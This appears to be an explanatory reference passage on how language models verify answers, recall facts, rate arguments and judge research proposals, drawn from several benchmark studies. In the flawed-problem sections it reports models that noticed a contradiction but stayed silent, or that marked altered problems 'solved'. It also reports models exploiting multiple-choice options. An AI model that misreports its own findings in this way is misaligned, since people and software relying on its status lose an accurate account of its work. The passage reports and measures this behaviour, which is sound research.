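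Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, made 1,200 flawed maths problems and gave them to 15 models, first as written and then with an instruction to check for errors. Half of the problems contain a statement that contradicts the rest of the question. The other half include a faulty worked solution and ask the model to continue it or answer something else, rather than assess it. A model succeeded if its response pointed out the flaw.

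| Model | Flaw pointed out, unprompted | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Without the instruction, models found direct contradictions easiest to report. They did worst when they had to continue a faulty solution, the case closest to an inverse question. They also reported fewer flaws in harder problems.

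DeepSeek-R1 noticed at least some of the flaws it failed to mention. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, which the problem also gives as 182 yards. The model noticed the conflict in its reasoning, went back and forth over it, and then answered without mentioning it. On the easiest problems, its responses averaged 956 tokens for sound versions and 2,590 for flawed ones. When it was instructed to check, its responses to the flawed versions averaged 1,014 tokens, apparently because reporting a contradiction took far less text than working around one.

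Yang and Wang found a similar split between noticing a flaw and reporting it in much newer models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and one made physically impossible by a single change. They required two independent numerical methods to agree on every answer, citing an audit of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, that revised almost half of its items. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them about flaws.

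Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". In one problem, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when the other data imply that it lifts. Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, ignored the gauge and solved the rest. An engineer reading the reply would see this, but software that reads only the status would not. (AI raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, classified these responses, and numerical checks supported the classification. No human expert reviewed it.)

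The wording of the status made a large difference. Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", asked for the type of defect and a reason, and ran both formats on four models.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
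| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems because of their vigilance. Results from a single run are also uncertain, since Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same impossible problems in earlier runs with the "cannot solve" format.

The rates of silence probably don't carry over to inverse questions. An impossible problem has no right answer, so repairing it can be a reasonable way to help, whereas a model asked about a wrong solution can simply say the solution is wrong. But the verdict can still fail to match what the model noticed, so an examiner who scores only verdicts should also read some of the critiques. The many false rejections under MR-GSM8K's leading prompt suggest that the effect of wording carries over too.

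Yang and Wang's simpler mechanics problems allow a rough comparison between flaws in solutions and flaws in questions. The warning in this table told models to check the problem and offered "flawed" as a status.

| Model | Planted errors found in solutions (of 21) | Flawed questions rejected, no warning (of 20) | Flawed questions rejected, with warning (of 20) | Valid questions rejected, with warning (of 20) |
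|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 15 | 8 |

Without a warning, most of these models were far worse at rejecting flawed questions than at finding errors in solutions. The warning removed most of that difference, so the difference seems to have depended more on whether the model was asked to check than on where the flaw was. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which also rejected 8 of the 20 valid questions when warned.

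## Recalling facts and recognising them

A verifier can check the steps of a worked maths solution, or test a bare answer by solving the problem itself. Neither method works on the claim that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, because nothing in the sentence shows whether the year is right and the year can't be calculated. Related facts occasionally help, for example when a claimed date falls before the city existed. Otherwise, a model without web access can judge the claim only if its training left some trace of the fact. With a weak trace, the model may recognise 1927 as correct even if it couldn't recall the year when asked.

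Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre tested this in *The Future of Facts* by teaching models invented facts and measuring recall and recognition during training. They distinguish three kinds of generation–verification gap, which here means the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A factual gap is between recalling something and recognising it. A computational gap occurs when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is between appreciating good work and producing it, as with most readers, who can admire Shakespeare's writing but not match it.

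The researchers chose facts because the right answers are clear and because they could control which training sentences contained each fact. Mathematical skill, by contrast, seems to draw on a huge number of scattered examples, and people don't agree on the right answers in matters of taste. The researchers also give a reason to expect a gap between judging facts and producing them, which is that a model giving a verdict only has to choose between two words, while a model producing an unfamiliar name has to get every part of it right.

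### Teaching models invented facts

The researchers used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One is that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded statements of each fact. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only statements and none of the test questions.

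| Test | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Hoibalbali |
| Verification, correct answer supplied | Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Yes |
| Verification, incorrect answer supplied | Is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria? | No |

Each verification question came in two versions, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect, so a model that always answered yes would get one of the two wrong.

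The training had three phases. In the first, acquisition, the models learned the facts. In the second, continual learning, they trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. In the third, updating, models that had learned the original facts trained on the same sentences with new answers.

To account for chance, the researchers define a verification score that subtracts what a verifier could get by always giving the more common verdict. When half of the supplied answers are wrong, this deduction is 50 points, so a perfect verifier scores 50 while a perfect solver scores 100, and the two scores are still not on the same scale. For the three training phases, the researchers plot balanced accuracy without the deduction.

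### Models recognised facts before they could recall them

In all eight models, verification improved before generation did. At some stages, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap shrank as both abilities approached their maximum, except in the smaller Phi-4 model, which kept a gap throughout. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily without reflecting the gap.

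A model that re-solved each question could not produce this result, because with near-zero recall it would reject nearly everything. These models had evidently learned something that the direct question did not detect, but they may not have learned the full fact. The wrong pairings in the paper's appendix pair the invented drug with a real disease. A model could therefore get full marks by accepting any statement that joins two invented names and rejecting any that mentions a real disease, without knowing which drug cures which disease. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease would have been a stricter test, but the researchers avoided such pairs because they considered the right answer undefined.

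When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. These models would seem to have forgotten most of the facts on a direct test, but to have kept many of them on an inverse test.

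### When a fact changes

Suppose the new sentences say that the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Dorvelane (a name made up for this example). After this kind of update, the models typically responded as follows:

| Question | Right response | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Dorvelane | Dorvelane |
| Is Dorvelane the cure? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Hoibalbali the cure? | No | Yes |

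The direct question suggests that the model has replaced the old fact. An inverse test would suggest the same if it supplied Dorvelane as the correct answer and the malaria statement as the incorrect one, because this model's balanced accuracy would be 100%. If the examiner supplied the old cure as the incorrect answer instead, the model would accept both answers and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. An examiner therefore has to test rival answers to the same question to find the contradiction.

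The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They attribute it to the models never having seen a sentence saying that the old answer was wrong, and note that real updates seldom include one. The invented facts leave some doubt, though. A disease can have two cures, so accepting both is not always a contradiction. A model might also accept any invented drug it had seen before, even one that had never appeared with this disease.

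A test on real facts deals with both problems. The Billboard Hot 100 ranks songs every week, with only one song at each rank. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about songs that had not held a given rank in a given week. Some were random songs from the top 10, while others had held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later. The models' odds of rejecting the second kind were roughly 40% lower. A model that rejected 80% of the random songs would therefore reject about 70% of the others.

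Part of this effect must be confusion about dates, because a song that reached the rank a week later is not an outdated answer. Gemini 3 Flash was about equally likely to accept songs from earlier and later weeks. GPT-5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks, which better fits the idea that the model retains outdated facts.

### How large the gap is in deployed models

The researchers also tested six commercial models on share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models had to produce each figure, and to recognise it by accepting the true figure and rejecting an altered one. They could usually do both for recent, well-covered events and neither for obscure or old ones. For events in between, they recognised figures that they could not produce.

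Basketball games from around 2013 fall into this middle range. GPT-5.4 produced the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If it had recalled half of the scores and guessed on the rest, accepting 80% of the true scores would have meant rejecting only 70% of the altered ones. Partial knowledge could explain the difference, since a model that can recall only who won can reject 95–99 without being able to produce the true score of 104–99.

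The researchers imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If they asked GPT-5.4 about each score separately, and its two verdicts were independent, it should accept only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10% and neither 18%. Asking about rival answers is therefore more informative than asking for the score, although the model would contradict itself in the 10% of cases where it accepts both.

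The evidence for a gap is much weaker when the results are averaged over all years and the three kinds of fact. The last column below is this reference's own calculation.

| Model | Facts produced | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Published gap | Chance-corrected verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 points | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 points | 0.25 |
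| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 points | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 points | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 points | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 points | 0.34 |

The published gap is balanced accuracy minus the share of facts produced, with no correction for guessing. The largest gap belongs to GPT-5.4 nano, whose verdicts were less accurate than chance. After correction, the other five models judge facts about as well as they produce them, or slightly worse. The correction also removes the pattern behind the researchers' conclusion that the gap is wider in smaller models. GPT-5.4's averages are almost exactly what a model would get if it knew 45% of the facts and called two-thirds of the remaining statements true at random. The basketball result still stands, but these averages mean that verdicts fell short of recall elsewhere.

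Refusals also lowered the direct scores. GPT-5.4 nano declined to answer most direct questions about the less well-covered facts, while no model refused to give a verdict. Some verdicts had little to do with memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate, and elsewhere it wrote that the numbers might be a made-up test.

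Lu and colleagues found that factual tasks gain little from a verifier. This is consistent with a gap between recalling facts and recognising them, for two reasons. Their factual questions were multiple choice, so the solver could already recognise the answer instead of recalling it. The gap also closes on facts that models know well.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to look for knowledge that models store but fail to recall. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

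Models had particular trouble when a question reversed the order in which the passage named things. For example, they can more easily say where Oasis played its first gig than which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in the reversed order. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The models could evidently recognise many answers they failed to recall, although the options may also have been easier to eliminate in one direction than the other.

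Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models designed for reasoning could not otherwise recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found that more reasoning left recall unchanged and mostly made the GPT models more willing to accept statements. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. But Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with some, while Davidson and colleagues compared a low setting with a medium one. Reasoning may also help models recall a name more than an exact price or score.

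### What multiple-choice options give away

A multiple-choice question, like an inverse question, lets a model recognise the answer. But it also guarantees that one option is right, so the model can rule out wrong options or pick the most plausible one. A model checking a single answer has no such guarantee.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models the same 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the four options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Guessing explains only part of the drop, since the 82.3% is still about 76% after correcting for it. Without options, the lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

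The drop probably overstates how much the models relied on recognition, because some of the questions, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a particular molar, make little sense without their options. But Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, also found that large models used information in the options when they could reason after seeing them. When models did their reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

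Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, screened out questions that depended on their options and rewrote the rest in several forms. These are the results for GLM4-9B, a small open model, before any extra training, with a correction for guessing added here:

| Form | Score | Guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
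| Open question | 26.6% | About 0% | 27% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | About 0% | 25% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | At most about 25% | At least 30% |

The true-or-false form is an inverse question that asks for a verdict, and its raw score is 36 points higher than that of open questions. The correction removes almost all of this difference. Multiple choice keeps a small advantage, which may come from comparing the options with one another.

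## Judging arguments that have no answer key

If an examiner asks a model whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, there is no record to mark the answer against, as there would be for the score of a basketball game. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual. They have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments.

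In the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) benchmark, a model reads a position and an argument against it, then rates the argument. It scores well if its ratings agree with those of human experts.

This only works if experts who disagree about conclusions can still agree about arguments. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when there are infinite amounts of happiness. If Alice has already said she is considering only finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people on both sides can see that. Cooper and colleagues add that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important.

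This is decent evidence that experts can agree on whether an argument is relevant. Agreeing on its strength may be harder, since a convinced utilitarian has a reason to suspect a mistake in any argument against utilitarianism.

Cooper and colleagues claim that people can assess arguments more easily than conclusions, which makes the benchmark easier to mark. They don't claim that rating an argument is easier for a model than reaching a conclusion, and LMCA couldn't test that because nobody can score the conclusions.

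### What the experts rated

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current dataset has 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the point under attack |
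| Strength | How successfully the argument attacks that point |
| Correctness | How far its claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
| Single issue | How far it sticks to one point |
| Overall | The quality of the argument as a whole |

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One argument against it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes and could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. A second argument is that the other premise contains a moral claim. It does, because it implies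 that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this argument 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 rated the bad argument 0.9 and called it excellent. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

Experts agree less on an argument's strength and centrality (how important the point it attacks is) than on its overall rating. Four experts rated an argument that approval voting forces people to vote strategically. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The expert who rated the argument strongest also thought it attacked a fairly minor point. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise multiplying strength by centrality instead of using either alone.

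### The score and its ceiling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant difference in generosity. Here are two invented judges:

| | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
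|---|---|---|---|
| Argument 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Argument 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Argument 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Argument 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score | | 100 | 22 |

Judge A overrates three of the four arguments and gets full marks, because its ratings are evenly spaced relative to the experts'. Judge B matches the experts exactly on three arguments but falls for the worst one. (One mistake matters far less among 1,461 arguments than among four.)

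Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would not score 100. Based on how closely raters agree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would score about 85. If raters make independent errors of equal size, as is usually assumed, an ideal judge's correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters. A ceiling of 85, or a correlation of 0.85, would then mean that two experts' ratings correlate at about 0.72, so a model at the ceiling would match an expert's ratings better than a second expert would.

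This treats all disagreement as random error. But Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and at least 782 arguments have only one of the 2,140 ratings. If Cooper has consistent opinions that other philosophers don't share, a model could gain points by learning them. The best safeguard is a set of about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues report that raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with the raters.

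The style of the arguments is another weakness. In the 2025 version of the dataset, model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by picking up on these differences in style.

### How models have scored

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent (for example, it should not rate "A and B" as more likely than A), and DTBench tests decision theory. With LMCA capped at about 85 and the others at 100, the highest realistic index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

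On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of 2.1 points. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

The 2025 paper used another measure, based on pairs of arguments against the same position. When a judge puts a pair in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between the experts' ratings of the two arguments, so the loss is large for preferring a much worse argument and small for confusing two similarly rated ones. Random ratings gave an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5, the best judge, had a loss of 0.080, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random.

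Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Of ten models tested with and without it, six did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, and most of the differences were small. On olympiad proofs, by contrast, GPT-5 had gained a good deal from longer reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

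### Decision theory with right answers

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone can predict the model's choices, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. In an invented example, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave an open box of $1,000 alone. If the question is what evidential decision theory recommends, the right answer is to take only the closed box, because the theory judges an act by what it indicates about the world. Whether the theory is correct is a conceptual question, and philosophers still disagree about it.

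Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, but this doesn't show that models are better at answering conceptual questions than at judging arguments. DTBench covers one narrow field and asks only questions whose correct answer is among the options, while LMCA covers many fields and measures a correlation whose realistic maximum is 85. A model could also understand perfectly what each decision theory recommends and still be a poor judge of the arguments for and against it.

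### Scoring the arguments that models write

A better comparison would have models both write and rate arguments about the same positions. Cooper and colleagues have a method for scoring the writing. If a position already has three rated arguments against it, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it using the rubric, with the three earlier arguments and their ratings as examples. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but so far the index includes only judging. Even if it included both tasks, the scores would be on different scales, because writing would be scored by the quality of an argument and judging by a correlation.

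The method also depends on having a model that doesn't overrate weak arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a model's ratings by training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to give each LMCA argument a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The training penalized a rating more heavily the further it was from the expert's. The researchers repeated this on five different splits of the data, each time testing the model on arguments that were not in its training data.

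The trained model improved on all five splits and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from very weak arguments, which experts had rated 0.1 or lower. These are the results from one split:

| Author of the weak arguments | Number | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning. The selection of arguments also contributed, because Cooper and colleagues had picked some model-written arguments that judges disagreed about or rated too highly. After training, the model also stopped overrating weak arguments by people, and it kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments. This suggests that it learned more than to distrust text that sounds like a model's, although rewording leaves some clues in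 place, such as stock objections.

Three passes through the training data were evidently too few. On one split, the researchers continued to twelve, and the average ranking loss kept falling:

| Training | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

A few hundred rated arguments were enough to halve the loss, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability it needed. It may also have learned some of Cooper's personal standards, and distinguishing that from the ability to judge arguments would require ratings from people outside the project.

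### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

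| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with "strong" confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%, so most of these preferences were useless as labels. Discussion alone didn't help. The last row shows much better agreement but is based on fewer than 20 pairs of proposals.

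To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different research questions. They kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. Scores from the other researchers agreed with 77% of the labels.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The lowest-scoring model agreed with about 41%, and none of the others did clearly better or worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

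### Poor judgement or poor labels?

Random errors in the labels explain only a little of this. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that the label and the other researchers' scores each identify it with the same probability, q. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% then gives a q of about 87%, which is also the score a perfect judge would get. (The 77% is an estimate of another researcher's score, while LMCA's 85 is an estimate of an ideal judge's.) On the same assumptions, a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal 64% of the time, which is still poor.

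A bigger problem is that there are only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would on average have scored about 60%, which is what Fable 5 got. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains are some evidence of real skill, though both come from the same pairs.

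Part of the failure arose because models focused on how well a proposal answered its research question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs written for different questions. It must then have agreed with only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points. A model that scores below chance can therefore be applying a consistent standard that the researchers didn't share.

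The way the proposals were filtered may also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote many more proposals than the researchers saw, and model graders removed the ones they rated as weak. This probably removed many of the faults that models detect easily, much as REFUTE's filter removed the easiest programs to break. LMCA still contains many terrible arguments, which may help explain why Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scored near chance on TASTE.

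The labels could also be idiosyncratic. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A model that took the minority view in such a dispute would lose marks without having made an obvious mistake.

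The schedule in *TASTE* allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the paper's forum version objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

Low scores on TASTE therefore show that these models can't yet stand in for these researchers, but they are weak evidence that the models would choose worse research. Measuring the results of research avoids relying on researchers' taste, and models look much better on that kind of test. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). But designing experiments is a direct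 task, and the model could learn from each experiment before planning the next.

### Asking people to rule on one claim at a time

An answer key can also be missing because a question is too hard for people to answer or mark. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, propose counting an answer as correct if other models fail to find a demonstrable error in it. They call this critique-resilient benchmarking. It works as a contest between two models:

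1. The first model writes a question and its own answer. The second may challenge either one, and a successful challenge removes the question.
2. The second model answers the question. The first must accept the answer or point out a specific fault, with evidence such as a counterexample.
3. If there is a dispute, the two models debate it and a panel of other models votes. Unless the panel is unanimous, a person decides.

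The person only has to decide something like whether one counterexample refutes one step, not certify a whole proof. An answer also fails if it omits too much for anyone to check it.

Marro and colleagues tried this on 44 areas of mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions. That is reassuring, but it is an easy test to pass, since almost any sensible exam would rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. More impressively, scores calculated from some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for a prediction based only on how often answers succeed.

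Weak models also seemed able to settle the disputes. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, but it agreed with the human rulings 93% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that ruling on a claim is simpler than writing questions or answers. This is plausible, because the debate has already narrowed the dispute to one point. But the published percentages are all consistent with a sample of just 61 rulings, and a judge that upheld every claim would also show high agreement if the human judges upheld most of them.

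The method's main weakness is that an error nobody finds counts as a correct answer. If a model answers half the questions correctly and its critics catch 60% of its mistakes, it will appear to get 70% right. A stronger model that answers 80% correctly but makes subtler mistakes, of which the critics catch only 30%, will appear to get 94% right. Better critics would lower both figures, so a score has meaning only relative to the critics who produced it.

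Marro and colleagues chose mathematics because a wrong answer there usually contains a specific error that someone can point to. They warn against extending the method to subjects where this isn't true, and leave open whether it could work for ethics or policy. The argument about Aunt Dahlia contains such an error, but an objection to utilitarianism can be good without proving utilitarianism wrong.
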